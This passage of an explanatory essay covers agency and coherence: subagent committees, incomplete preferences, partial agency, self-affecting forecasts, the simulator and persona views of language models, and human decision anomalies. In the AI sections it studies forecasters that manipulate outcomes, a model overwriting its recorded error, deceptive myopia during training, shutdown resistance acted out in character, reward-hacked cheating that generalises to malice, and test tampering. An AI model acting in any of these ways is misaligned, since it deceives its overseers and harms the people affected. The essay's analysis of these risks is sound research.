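She behaves exactly like a committee of two in which either member can veto any change. One member wants pepperoni regardless of the mushrooms, and the other wants mushrooms regardless of the pepperoni. Both approve of an extra topping, but each blocks any swap that would remove their topping.

Wentworth generalises this to any cycle-free preferences over a finite set of options. He gives each option a position along several dimensions, so that the committee prefers one option to another exactly when the first is higher on every dimension. Each dimension is one member's utility function. The pizza example needs two members, and an ordinary utility maximiser needs only one.

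The construction also covers preferences that depend on how someone reached her present situation. Wentworth imagines preferring New York to Boston after coming from Washington, and Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. Financial markets depend on their history in the same way. Traders accept only the trades they like, but the order of events determines which traders become rich, and so which assets the market as a whole holds. Two histories can therefore end with the same prices and different portfolios. Economists say such a market has no representative agent, meaning no single utility function describes it.

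Human behaviour also looks highly path-dependent, so Wentworth hypothesises that in most situations it approximates the choices of a committee of utility maximisers. He bets that a complete scan of a human brain would reveal several optimisers negotiating, although he suspects that neither this picture nor the single-optimiser one is complete. The mathematics does not prove that the brain contains such a committee, only that a committee would make the same choices. It also does not cover uncertain outcomes, and he calls extending it to them a wide-open problem. Unanimity also seems a poor description of the woman with the alarm, because part of her did want to run. One reader of the essay suggested that people who act against their better judgement have groups of subagents fighting for control. Another replied that only the subagents strong enough to block a particular decision need to agree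 to it.

### The difference between a gap and a tie

Wentworth's pizza eater has incomplete preferences, which violate the completeness axiom. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that nothing forces a capable agent to satisfy that axiom. Having to choose between two options doesn't make an agent's preferences complete, he says, because it can lack a preference in two ways. An agent that is indifferent between the options will prefer whichever one gets a small bonus, while an agent with incomplete preferences may still prefer neither.

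Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot if a dollar is added to it. But she might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and still have none if a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap.

Choice data can reveal such gaps, at least under certain assumptions. In *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025) give every option an upper and a lower utility, so some pairs can go unranked. They show that an instrumental variable can be used to reject the hypothesis that everyone's preferences are complete, and they apply their methods to Ohio's 2018 midterm elections. An instrument here is roughly something that can affect choices without affecting utilities, such as, perhaps, the order of the boxes on the airline's form. If the order changes how many passengers take the €400,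 some of them may not have had a ranking of the options, though others may just have been careless.

Completeness matters for the other axioms as well. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson claims to give compelling money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence. Thornley points out that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms assume completeness. Wald's complete class theorem also assumes completeness. If the money pump for completeness fails, much of the remaining argument loses its support.

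### One example, several choice rules

Consider a violinist who is also a qualified teacher. She can have a teaching job at €40,000 a year (A), the same job at €41,000 (A+), or a place in an orchestra (B). She prefers A+ to A, and has no preference between either of them and B. In Wentworth's terms she is a committee of two, whose utilities might be these:

| | A: teaching, €40,000 | A+: teaching, €41,000 | B: orchestra |
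|---|---|---|---|
| Member who favours teaching | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Member who favours music | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The money pump for completeness starts with her holding A+. Someone offers her the orchestra in exchange, and she might accept, since she has no preference between the two. He then offers her A in exchange for the orchestra, and she might accept again. If she made both trades, she would have lost €1,000 a year and gained nothing.

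Under Wentworth's 2019 rule, an agent with no preference between two options keeps the one it has. The member who favours teaching vetoes the first exchange, so the money pump never starts. This requires no foresight or promises. However, the rule can also make her miss a gain. Suppose she has A and can reach A+ only through the orchestra. The same member vetoes the first step, so she stays at €40,000 although both members would prefer €41,000.

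Thornley treats a gap in her preferences as permission to choose either option. The pump is then possible, but her preferences never require her to go along with it. She can avoid it by never taking an option worse than one she has already turned down. For example, if she gives up A+ for the orchestra, she will then refuse A.

The policy never makes her act against her preferences, provided her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming, and she can predict her later choices. Suppose it required her to keep B when she preferred A to B. By transitivity, she would also prefer A+ to B. Both possible outcomes of giving up A+ would then have been worse than keeping it, and she would have foreseen this and kept A+.

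As worded, Thornley's policy depends on which options she has already turned down, so it does not require her to take the orchestra on her way from A to A+. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, gives a rule that does. At each point she considers every plan still open to her and discards any that leads to something worse than another plan would. She then follows any remaining plan that was not worse than any alternative at an earlier stage. With A, A+ and B all within reach, she discards every plan that ends at A, so she finishes with A+ or B. Petersen proves that someone who follows this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when outcomes are uncertain. She need not commit to a plan, because she can reconsider at every step and will not regret the earlier ones.

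In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell withdraw the claim that a veto committee does nothing wrong. The researcher Nate Soares had persuaded Wentworth that its members would do better by making a deal. In the violinist's case, one member agrees not to veto the move from A to B, and the other agrees not to veto the move from B to A+. Together they then rank A+ above B and B above A, and a utility function can represent this ranking.

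The deal can be unfair if some offers are more common than others. Suppose there are a hundred violinists like her: 40 have A, 40 have B and 20 have A+. Ten of those with A will get an offer of B, and 20 of those with B will get an offer of A+. Nobody gets a second offer, and each committee must decide on the contract before it knows which violinist it belongs to.

| | A | B | A+ | Average utility, teaching member | Average utility, music member |
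|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 40 | 40 | 20 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Both members give up the veto | 30 | 30 | 40 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Music member gives it up only if a coin lands heads | 30 | 40 | 30 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The music member would reject the plain contract because too many violinists leave the orchestra. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising the contract with a coin toss. The average number in the orchestra then stays at 40, ten violinists move from A to A+, and both members gain. If the coin lands tails, the committee prefers both B and A+ to A but still won't exchange one for the other. A utility function that ranks B and A+ equally also fits these preferences.

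Wentworth and Lorell argue that the same trick works whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and a third. They conclude that such preferences are unstable, because the agent has an incentive to complete them. They describe the argument as intuitive and not fully rigorous, and list several conditions for it. The members must expect the same offers, or they may not agree on fair odds. They must also be short-sighted while trading but far-sighted when they sign the contract. That combination is odd in a single mind, but makes sense if a designer, evolution or a training process sets the preferences beforehand.

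### Whether the gaps survive

Petersen replies that Wentworth and Lorell tacitly assume a choice rule under which the agent passes up sure gains. Under a different rule, the agent has nothing to gain from a contract, so it does not need a utility function to avoid passing up sure gains.

| | Has A+; offers of B, then A | Has A; offers of B, then A+ | Foresight needed | Commitment needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
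| Veto committee | Keeps A+ | Keeps A | None | None |
| Petersen's rule | Ends with A+ or B | Ends with A+ or B | About the offers, at each choice | None, but she must remember earlier options |
| Committee with the coin-toss contract | Keeps A+ | Ends with A+ or B, depending on the coin | About the offers, when signing | A binding contract |

In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth doubted that the preferences of Petersen's agent remain incomplete in any useful sense. He argued that once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves as though it had complete preferences that favour that plan, so its preferences become complete at the first step.

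Petersen replied that one choice does not determine a ranking. A violinist who picks the orchestra (B) over A and A+ today might pick A+ if she faced the same three options again. A utility function that ties A+ with B allows both choices, but it predicts that she will always choose B+, the orchestra with a little more pay, if that option is added. Someone with a gap in her preferences may still choose A+.

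Both points can be true, because Wentworth is describing behaviour within a single plan and Petersen is describing choices across fresh starts. The gap matters to an observer who meets many copies of a system, each facing a new decision, because it affects what the copies will do. It matters less for one long-lived agent that decided at the outset what it would do in every situation.

An agent that has not foreseen its later options can lose some of its freedom to choose. Suppose the violinist turns down A+ for the orchestra and then gets an unexpected offer of A. To avoid ending up with something worse than the A+ she turned down, she must keep the orchestra, even though she does not prefer it to A. Petersen calls this effect trammelling and proves a limit on it. If the options fall into groups, with every option comparable to those in its own group and to none outside it, the agent can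 always choose between at least as many options as there are groups. The violinist's options form two groups, so A+ and the orchestra both stay open. The proof assumes that preferences are transitive and that chance plays no part in what happens between choices.

Thornley and Petersen show that a capable agent can have incomplete preferences without wasting anything. They do not show that training tends to produce such agents or that it would preserve the gaps in their preferences. Wentworth and Lorell identify a process that could close those gaps, but it requires something to enforce the contract between the parties.

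Markets have courts to enforce contracts, but Wentworth and Lorell note that most economists still deny that real markets have a representative agent. They suggest that somebody could get rich by arranging the missing contracts. Traders may also disagree too much about the future to find terms that suit them all. A person's successive selves have no court, so Ainslie's early riser keeps her bargain only as long as she believes that one lie-in will lead to others. An AI system's developers can change its preferences directly by training it further, but training would favour complete preferences only if gaps in them reduced the system's reward.

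## The view that predictors and language models are only partly agents

Ainslie's early riser fits no single utility function because her successive selves disagree. A system with only one goal can also fall short of full agency, if it never uses some of its means of reaching that goal. A weather forecaster tries to make her forecasts match the weather. If she owned a cloud-seeding plane, she could improve the match by making it rain on days when she had forecast rain, but nobody expects a forecaster to do that. In *Partial Agency* (2019), Abram Demski uses the term "partial agency" for optimising through some of the routes by which one's outputs affect one's score while ignoring others.

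Omohundro's chess robot is a full agent in this sense. It treats anything that affects its chances of winning as a means to winning, including its own power supply and the money in banks. If language models are only partial agents, they may be very capable and still not resist being unplugged.

### Three names for ignoring a route

Demski brings together three descriptions of the idea. One is the stop-gradient, a term from neural network training. Training follows the gradient, the direction of change in a network's internal numbers that most improves its score. A programmer can have the software treat a quantity as constant when computing the gradient, even though the network influences it. The network then never learns to improve its score by changing that quantity.

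Game theory contains the same device. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing her strategy while everyone else's stays the same. Demski writes the condition for one player as

$$a^* = \arg\max_a f(a, a^*)$$

The first argument of *f* is what she does, and the second is what the other players expect her to do. She chooses the best action while treating their expectations as fixed. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If others know that a driver goes straight unusually often, they will swerve more, but a player who satisfies this equation ignores that advantage.

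The second description is myopia. If a training process rewards each round of a game separately, it strengthens whatever does well in the current round, even if later rounds suffer.

Demski describes partial agency in terms of directionality. An accuracy measure records only the mismatch between beliefs and the world, and changing either one would reduce it. People who want the truth change their beliefs to fit the world, but when the world differs from what they want, they try to change the world rather than their wants. Demski also counts an AI system that respects its off button as a partial agent, because it doesn't resist shutdown to make sure that it finishes its task.

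He had long assumed that agents eventually become full agents, and that engineering partial ones would mean working against immense pressure toward full agency. His examples made him less sure. Partial agency seems to be everywhere in nature, and even a full agent needs something like it to keep its beliefs accurate.

### A forecast that changes the outcome

Suppose a newspaper's forecasting program announces the probability that a charity appeal will reach its target. Donors like to back a success, so if the program announces *p*, the appeal succeeds with probability *q* = 0.1 + 0.8*p*. The program's score is its squared error, the squared difference between *p* and the outcome, with success counting as 1 and failure as 0. Its expected error is

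$$E(p) = q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = 0.1 + 0.6\,p(1-p)$$

| Announced probability | Actual probability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

A learner that assumes its announcement doesn't affect the outcome moves the announcement towards the success rate it observes. If it starts by announcing 0.9, 82% of appeals succeed, so it lowers its announcement to 0.82. Then 75.6% succeed, so it lowers the announcement again. It eventually settles at 0.5, the only announcement that matches the success rate it produces.

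A learner that optimises through its own influence moves in the opposite direction. From 0.9 it moves up to 1, because a confident announcement makes success likely and a likely success is easy to predict. From 0.3 it would move down to 0. Either way its error falls to 0.10, although the outcomes it now announces as certain fail to occur one time in ten. The honest learner has settled on the announcement with the highest expected error of any.

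The slopes that the two learners follow explain this. When *q* is held fixed, the slope of the error is 2(*p* − *q*), which equals 0.4(*p* − 0.5). When *q* responds to *p*, the slope is −1.2(*p* − 0.5). The slopes have opposite signs everywhere except at 0.5, so every step that improves the forecast by one learner's measure worsens it by the other's.

Squared error is a proper scoring rule, so it rewards honest reports as long as the report does not affect the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that no strictly proper rule does this in general once reports affect outcomes. It also shows that, under fairly mild assumptions about how reports affect outcomes, the best-scoring report is almost never exactly honest unless it lies at the edge of the range. Language models train on a logarithmic score,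 which has no upper limit on its penalty for false certainty. Under that score, the second learner would stop short of certainty but still report about 0.96 when the true probability was 0.87.

Choosing a better-designed score helps only a little. For questions with two possible answers, Oesterheld and colleagues construct scores that make the dishonesty as small as one likes, but the stakes then vary enormously from one probability to another. With three or more answers, no proper score can reduce the dishonesty below a level that depends on how strongly the forecast can affect the outcome.

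An honest forecast can still cause harm. In one example, an AI's published forecast of a bank run affects whether customers withdraw their money, and forecasts of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run would each prove accurate once published. A learner that treats the outcome as independent of its forecast and adjusts gradually will end at 10% if it starts below 60%, and at 90% if it starts above, though nothing in its training favours either result. A learner that minimises squared error partly by influencing the outcome will instead forecast that a run is certain, which raises the chance of one to almost 95%.

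### The Parable of Predict-O-Matic

In Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a forecasting system designed to be accurate ends up interfering with the world. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* distinguishes several problems in the story and looks for real examples of each.

One problem is that people act on the system's answers, so a forecast that stocks will rise can make them rise. This can happen with a partial learner too, as in the bank example. A forecast can also help prevent what it predicts. In the summer of 2014, one projection gave up to 1.4 million Ebola cases by early 2015 if nobody intervened further. The alarm it caused helped bring about the response that kept the number far lower. If the charity's donors reacted against the forecast in this way, so that *q* was 0.9 − 0.8*p*, both learners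 would announce 0.5. The gap between the learners' forecasts therefore depends on how the world responds as well as on how they learn.

Another problem is a preference for a predictable world. The learner that announces 0 or 1 favors whichever result is easier to predict, regardless of whether the charity gets its money. The story's extreme example of a predictable world is Orwell's image of a boot stamping on a human face forever.

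Prediction markets create the opposite incentive. A trader who pays 10 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the mayor resigns has a reason to make the mayor resign, and she makes more money if the event was thought unlikely when she bought the contract. In 2017 an unknown pollster published a survey that had the singer Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. The price of a bet on her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before recovering to 70. The political scientist Michael McDonald suspected that the pollster published the survey partly to move the market, which the pollster denied.

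The last problem appears late in the story, when part of the predictor turns out to be a cluster of connections that thinks strategically. The learning algorithm keeps this cluster because its forecasts are useful, and the cluster can sacrifice a little accuracy for its own purposes. The training process might therefore be only partly an agent, in exactly the way Demski describes, and still produce a full agent.

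### Whether training keeps a learner partial

Demski finds it puzzling that partial agents exist, because an agent that uses every route to a better score should eventually outcompete one that uses only some. He tentatively suggests that ordinary learning does not reward using every route.

Suppose that a network answers a series of questions, and that some pattern in its connections makes the answer to question 1 slightly worse in order to make question 2 easy. This manipulation raises the loss on question 1 by 0.1 and lowers the loss on question 2 by 0.5, so the network's total loss falls by 0.4. But training on question 2 strengthens any pattern that helps produce the easy answer, whether or not it contributed to the manipulation. Demski compares patterns that only exploit the easy question to parasites, because they benefit from the manipulation without making the answer to question 1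 worse. Meanwhile, training on question 1 keeps weakening the manipulative pattern until it no longer has any effect.

Demski notes an exception to this argument. If the same connections both carry out the manipulation and exploit it, they can receive enough credit to persist, though he calls this situation fragile. Reinforcement learning removes the protection entirely, because it is designed to credit earlier actions for later rewards.

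Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested the idea on tasks so simple that a learner would almost certainly find the manipulation if training rewarded it. In one, a learner predicts two random numbers that average zero, so without manipulation the best prediction is zero for both. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying on the next step and becomes easy to predict. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent did not exploit this.

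The researchers then added population-based training. This method trains many learners side by side, scores them regularly, and replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of the learners then manipulated the task, though the way they were scored had not changed. A learner that happens to make its own future easier scores well at the next comparison, and the method copies the whole learner, so free-riding behavior inside other learners can't get the credit. In a simulated news service, recommenders trained this way changed their users' interests sooner, faster and further than those trained without it.

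As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that none stayed long enough to benefit from its own manipulation. This worked on the simple tasks but not in the news service. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson reach a similar conclusion by theory. Training on past data doesn't reward a predictor for learning to steer outcomes, since it can't influence the past. But a search that picks training settings by total score would favour settings that restore the steering.

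In response to *Partial Agency*, Wei Dai raised a different worry, that training could produce a model whose goal is a low recorded error. Such a model would give good answers as long as that was the easiest way to keep the recorded error low. Once it understood enough about its own hardware, it might overwrite the memory where the error is recorded. It could do this without any interest in future questions, so it could be perfectly myopic. Demski agreed that a model can therefore be myopic without being directional. The charity forecaster is a milder case, since the dishonest learner gains on the same forecast it is making.

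Another reader doubted that training would produce such a goal. Evolution gave animals an aversion to pain, which is simple to specify, rather than a wish to spread their DNA, which takes a sophisticated model of the world to formulate. Dai replied that simpler goals would fit varied training data less well, so enough training might select the more exact goal. A further objection in the thread was that full agency may be easier to encode than agency with exceptions. A full agent could also behave myopically throughout training to deceive its trainers.

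Rohin Shah offered his own explanation. An ideal learning process would run the universe's whole history many times from the outside and improve the agent after each run. Real learning processes work on fragments, such as single questions or single games, and treat them as unconnected, so they can't reward influence that passes from one fragment to another. Demski answered that the separation into fragments isn't essential. His argument about parasites also applies to Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that weighs every possible program by its past accuracy and doesn't assume that the data come in unconnected pieces.

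Shah still expected partial agency to be unstable in capable systems. If a model is trying to maximise some simple function of the world's history, it can work out which routes its training left out and use them. Demski claimed only that training can favour partial agents while the rules of the game stay intact. He also suspected that the concept was confused, since it seems odd to call an agent "partial" just because it refuses to tamper with its own reward. The experiments support Demski's argument about gradient descent in small tasks, but they do not test Shah's case, because their learners could not reason about their own training.

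### Language models as predictors

In the first stage of training, a language model's predictions cannot affect the next token, which comes from a document somebody has already written. Training does reward one kind of foresight, in which computation at one token helps the network predict tokens several positions later. This is possible because the gradient flows back through the network's internal activations. It does not flow back through the choice of token, which the document has fixed.

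When people use the model, a program picks a token from its predictions, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model's outputs now determine its later inputs, which makes it a self-affecting forecaster. A system that optimised its accuracy across a whole conversation might write "ha ha ha ha" for pages, because that is easy to predict. The first stage of training would not have taught the model to do this, because it learned to continue each text as such texts usually continue, including texts it has partly written itself.

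The pseudonymous writer janus built a general account of language models on this feature in *Simulators* (2022). Janus compares a network trained purely on prediction to the laws of physics, and the people and machines in its text to the objects that obey those laws. Janus calls the network a simulator and the characters simulacra. On this account, the network can continue a general's orders and a pacifist's reply with equal skill without sharing the aims of either, just as the laws of physics apply to a bridge whether it stands or falls.

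A partial agent can therefore produce the behavior of a full one. If a character in a story tries to unplug Omohundro's chess robot, a network that continues the story accurately may well have the robot resist. The better the network predicts, the more competently the robot will resist. Janus holds that a predictor can simulate agents with any goals, and that only the predictor's ability limits how well they pursue them. Even if we proved that a network is a pure predictor, we would learn little about how the characters in its text behave.

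### Role play and the choice of a persona

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role play with large language models*, recommend describing a chatbot as playing a part. Their best-known illustration is the game of twenty questions. A user asks the model to think of an object, then asks it yes-or-no questions. When the user asks for the answer, the model names something that fits its earlier replies. If the user regenerates that answer, the model may name a different object that fits equally well. A human player would have chosen an object at the start, whereas the model may only be playing the role of someone who has.

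Proponents of this view say that a chatbot that pleads not to be shut down may be playing one of the many machines in fiction that plead for their lives. They don't find this reassuring, because a model with access to tools can act in character. For example, a model that can send email could send real emails while playing a desperate machine.

Companies choose the role by training models further to write as a helpful assistant. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Anthropic researchers propose that this later training mostly selects and refines a character that the network could already write. Each training example is evidence about the character. If an example shows the assistant doing something, characters who would do that become more likely, and so do their other typical traits.

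Suppose the network gives a 90% probability to the assistant being conscientious and 10% to its being unscrupulous. Suppose also that a conscientious programmer would cheat on a task uninvited 1% of the time, and an unscrupulous one 50% of the time. After one example of uninvited cheating, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the unscrupulous character to about 85%. If the instructions instead ask for the cheat, and the two characters comply 80% and 90% of the time, the same behaviour raises the probability only to about 11%, because both characters are almost equally likely to comply.

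This would explain why models that developers trained to cheat on programming tasks also became malicious in ways unrelated to programming, and why much of this wider effect disappeared when the training instructions explicitly permitted the cheating. A simple habit of cheating would not have spread to other behavior or depended on whether the cheating was permitted.

The researchers leave open how much of a model's behavior the assistant character explains. At one extreme, the network has no aims and only predicts what the assistant would do, while at the other it has its own aims and uses the assistant as a mask. If the mask view is right, some of the same tendencies should appear whichever character the network is writing, in ways that predicting the character would not explain. Successful impersonation of a helpful assistant doesn't show which view is right.

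### Where the agent might be

Suppose a small shop uses a language model to order its stock. A program sends the model the shop's instructions and the notes from earlier steps, places any order the model writes, saves new notes and repeats. The model writes in the character of a careful buyer. The shelves stay full and spending stays under budget, so "it is trying to keep the shop stocked" predicts the orders well. "It" could refer to the network, the buyer character, or the whole program with its instructions, tools and notes.

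Each reading predicts something different if the owner changes one part and keeps the others. Each entry below describes what would happen to the pattern of orders if the changed part alone accounted for it.

| What the owner changes | Network | Character | Program and its notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the same network write as a reckless buyer | Stays the same | Changes | Stays the same |
| Installs another company's network to write as the careful buyer | Changes | Stays the same | Stays the same |
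| Wipes the notes and rewrites the shop's targets | Stays the same | Stays the same | Changes |

In a real shop, each of the changes would probably have some effect, so it would be useful to learn which changes have large effects on which aims. The aim of keeping rice in stock plainly comes from the instructions. A reluctance to lie to suppliers might come from the character. A tendency to favour whichever supplier is listed first might come from the network and remain through every change of character. Kenton and colleagues' test applies to each part in the same way. If the orders change when the owner tells the system that rice no longer sells, she can find out which part she has to alter to stop that response.

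Where the aims are located also affects what a safety measure can achieve. If they belong to the character, training a better character is a good remedy, but an attacker who can change the character can undo that remedy. If the program holds the aims together through its notes, switching off one copy of the network won't end the project, because the next copy will read the notes and continue it. If the network has aims of its own, the owner could inspect the character and the notes thoroughly and still miss them.

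### The case for calling the whole system an agent

The description of language models as mere predictors best fits the first stage of their training. Developers now also use reinforcement learning on long tasks, in which a model may take hundreds of steps, read the result of each and receive a reward only at the end. If the task is to write a program and the program passes its tests, training reinforces the choices made along the way, including a note written at step 3 that proved useful at step 150. This training therefore rewards the model for using its outputs to influence its later inputs, which it could not do when predicting fixed documents.

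Treutlein and Hudson note that a standard reinforcement learning method, which tries out predictions and strengthens those that score well, brings back the incentive to steer the outcome. If the newspaper's charity forecaster were trained this way on the same squared error, it would learn to announce 0 or 1. The change in training method alone would turn it from a partial agent into a full one with respect to the appeal, even with the same score, donors and network.

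This kind of training also makes it harder to separate the network from the program around it. The reward depends on the network, its tools and its notes working together, so training adapts the network to its role in that program. A defender of the persona view can answer that the reward may only be selecting a more capable character, such as a tireless engineer. That answer becomes weaker as training grows longer and favours behaviour that no character in human writing would show. The Anthropic researchers leave open whether their account will hold up as developers do more of this training.

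Even so, full agency here has a limit. If each task ends with a reset, the reward does not depend on what happens afterwards, so the training remains myopic beyond that point. Demski argues that learning in general has such boundaries, because a learner has to face similar situations repeatedly to get feedback. This limit may do little to protect people affected by the system during a task that lasts several days. Tampering with the tests also happens within the task, so training rewards it unless the developers notice and penalise it.

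Philosophers have argued against the "only a predictor" view on other grounds. Goldstein and Lederman's *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025) approaches the question through interpretationism, the theory that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best make sense of its behaviour. Interpretationism is closely related to Dennett's intentional stance, but it makes a claim about what having a desire is, while the stance can be used merely as a method of prediction. Under interpretationism, learning that a system works by predicting tokens does not show that it wants nothing, just as learning about neurons does not show that people want nothing.

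Interpretationism also gives a reason to doubt the comparison with acting. An actor who plays Macbeth does not want to kill Duncan, and her behaviour outside the theatre is ample evidence of that. A model that writes as the assistant in nearly every conversation provides much less evidence of how it behaves outside the role. If "it wants to help the user" predicts what the model does across millions of conversations, including unusual ones, an interpretationist has good reason to say the system has that desire. The reason is weaker if a small change to the prompt replaces the desire with another, which experiments on model preferences can measure.

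Interpretationism does not support every description of a model that sounds natural in conversation. When a language model plays twenty questions, saying that it "has an object in mind" makes sense of each reply in a single run, but wrongly predicts that it will name the same object if the user regenerates the last reply. An interpretationist who looks at all the runs should therefore deny that the model had chosen an object, but can still say that it was trying to play the game.

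## How closely human choices fit a utility function

Since the 1950s, economists and psychologists have compared many of a person's choices to see whether one description fits them all, mostly using gambles for small sums of money. Some tests require only that the choices fit some utility function, while others apply the stricter standard of expected utility.

### The Allais paradox

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which many people violate the independence axiom. Yudkowsky's version, with a 90% chance of $5 million, is one of several. Allais's best-known version is easiest to follow as a random draw from a hundred numbered tickets. The table gives the prizes in millions of dollars.

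| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Gamble C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gamble D | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Many people prefer A to B, because A makes them millionaires for certain. Many of the same people prefer D to C, because both will probably pay nothing and D has the bigger prize. For an expected utility maximiser, these preferences would require

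$$\begin{aligned} u(1) &> 0.01\,u(0) + 0.10\,u(5) + 0.89\,u(1) \\ 0.90\,u(0) + 0.10\,u(5) &> 0.11\,u(1) + 0.89\,u(0) \end{aligned}$$

Subtracting 0.89 *u*(1) from both sides of the first line leaves 0.11 *u*(1) > 0.01 *u*(0) + 0.10 *u*(5). Subtracting 0.89 *u*(0) from both sides of the second leaves the same inequality reversed. No utility function satisfies both, however much the chooser dislikes risk.

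The table shows why the pattern violates the axiom. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D, so they give no reason to prefer either gamble in a pair. Without them, the choice between A and B is the same as the choice between C and D. The statistician Leonard Savage, a leading defender of expected utility, made the common choices when he first saw the problem. He then laid it out by ticket number, decided that he had made a mistake, and switched from D to C.

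Not everyone agrees that it is a mistake. Someone who takes B and draws ticket 1 will know that she gave up a guaranteed million, and she may care about that. A utility function can count that regret as part of the outcome, but this makes it a little more like Shah's all-purpose function.

### Prospect theory

Allais's example led theorists to look for models that drop independence and keep the other axioms. The most influential is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. It gives a gamble the value

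$$V = w(p_1)\,v(x_1) + w(p_2)\,v(x_2) + \dots + w(p_n)\,v(x_n)$$

The function *v* applies to gains and losses from a reference point, usually what the person has now, and it is steeper for losses. The function *w* turns each probability into a decision weight, which is typically too large for small probabilities and too small for large ones. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 version uses these formulas:

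$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{\alpha} & \text{for gains} \\ -\lambda(-x)^{\alpha} & \text{for losses} \end{cases} \qquad w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

If *λ* is 2, losing €100 counts twice as much as gaining €100. If *γ* is 0.61, a 1% chance gets a weight of 0.055 and a 99% chance a weight of 0.912. Raising a chance from 99% to 100% therefore adds 0.088 to its weight, while raising it from 10% to 11% adds only 0.009. This is why the risk of drawing ticket 1 matters so much in gamble B and so little in gamble D.

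The 1992 version also applies *w* to the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome, so the $1 million in gamble B gets the weight *w*(0.99) − *w*(0.10). If *v*(0) is 0, *v*(1) is 1 and *γ* is 0.61, the chooser takes A over B when *v*(5) is below 1.47, and D over C when it is above 1.05. Any value between these thresholds produces the Allais pattern. With undistorted probabilities, both thresholds are 1.1, so no value of *v*(5) can produce the pattern.

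As long as the reference point stays fixed, prospect theory ranks all gambles from best to worst. A person who followed it would have a utility function over gambles, though not an expected utility function. But the ranking can change when the reference point moves. The stranded passenger could have €400 now or a 50% chance of €1,000. Suppose the airline first credits her with €1,000, then makes her choose between a certain deduction of €600 and a 50% chance of losing the whole sum. Both versions offer the same final amounts with the same probabilities, in the same circumstances. With *α* at 0.88 and the same weights for gains and losses, prospect theory predicts that she takes the sure €400 when the form describes gains and gambles when it describes losses, so no function of the final amounts fits both choices.

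### Preference reversals

Changing the form of the question can have a similar effect. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people often choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. For example, a woman might choose a 90% chance of €10 over a 10% chance of €90, but set her lowest selling price at €8 for the first bet and €11 for the second.

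If she would also buy at those prices, a trader can sell her the long shot for €11, swap it for the bet she prefers, and buy that back for €8, leaving her with no bet and €3 less. She may have no price in mind until somebody asks for one. One common explanation for the inconsistency is that people asked for a price start from the prize and don't adjust enough for the odds, whereas people choosing between bets focus more on the odds.

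In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott reported that the effect persisted when people played for real money, though they had expected it to disappear under proper incentives.

The value of an option can also depend on its alternatives, which is called choice set dependence. Bruhin (2022) compares this with prospect theory and finds that the influence of the alternatives varies with the context of the choice. Prospect theory can't account for this influence because it values each gamble separately.

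### A measure of inconsistency

These examples show that expected utility theory does not describe people exactly, but they do not show how far off it is. To measure that, economists apply a method called revealed preference to larger sets of choices.

Suppose apples cost €1 and pears €2, and a shopper with €10 buys 2 apples and 4 pears. The next week apples cost €2 and pears €1, and she spends her €10 on 4 apples and 2 pears.

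| | Cost of 2 apples and 4 pears | Cost of 4 apples and 2 pears |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 (apples €1, pears €2) | **€10 (bought)** | €8 |
| Week 2 (apples €2, pears €1) | €8 | **€10 (bought)** |

In week 1 she could have bought the other basket plus €2 worth of extra fruit, so she seems to prefer 2 apples and 4 pears. In week 2 she could have bought 2 apples and 4 pears plus €2 worth of extra fruit, but she chose the other basket. If she always prefers more fruit to less, no utility function fits both purchases.

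The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out contradictions like this one, including those that run through several purchases. If a person chose basket *x* when she could have afforded *y*, economists say she revealed a preference for *x* over *y*. GARP requires that if a chain of such preferences leads from *x* to *y*, *x* was not cheaper than *y* when she bought *y*. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of choices from budgets like these satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function that rises with the amount of each good fits all of them.

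Almost everyone makes some errors, so Afriat also proposed an efficiency index. Every budget is multiplied by the same fraction when deciding which baskets the shopper could have afforded. The index is the largest fraction at which the contradictions disappear. If the shopper's budgets shrink from €10 to €8, neither of the baskets she rejected is cheaper than her budget, so her index is 0.8. She behaves like someone with fixed tastes who wastes up to 20% of her money.

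The index is lenient in that removing either half of a contradiction is enough to resolve it. If one rejected basket had cost €8 and the other €9.50, her score would have been 0.95.

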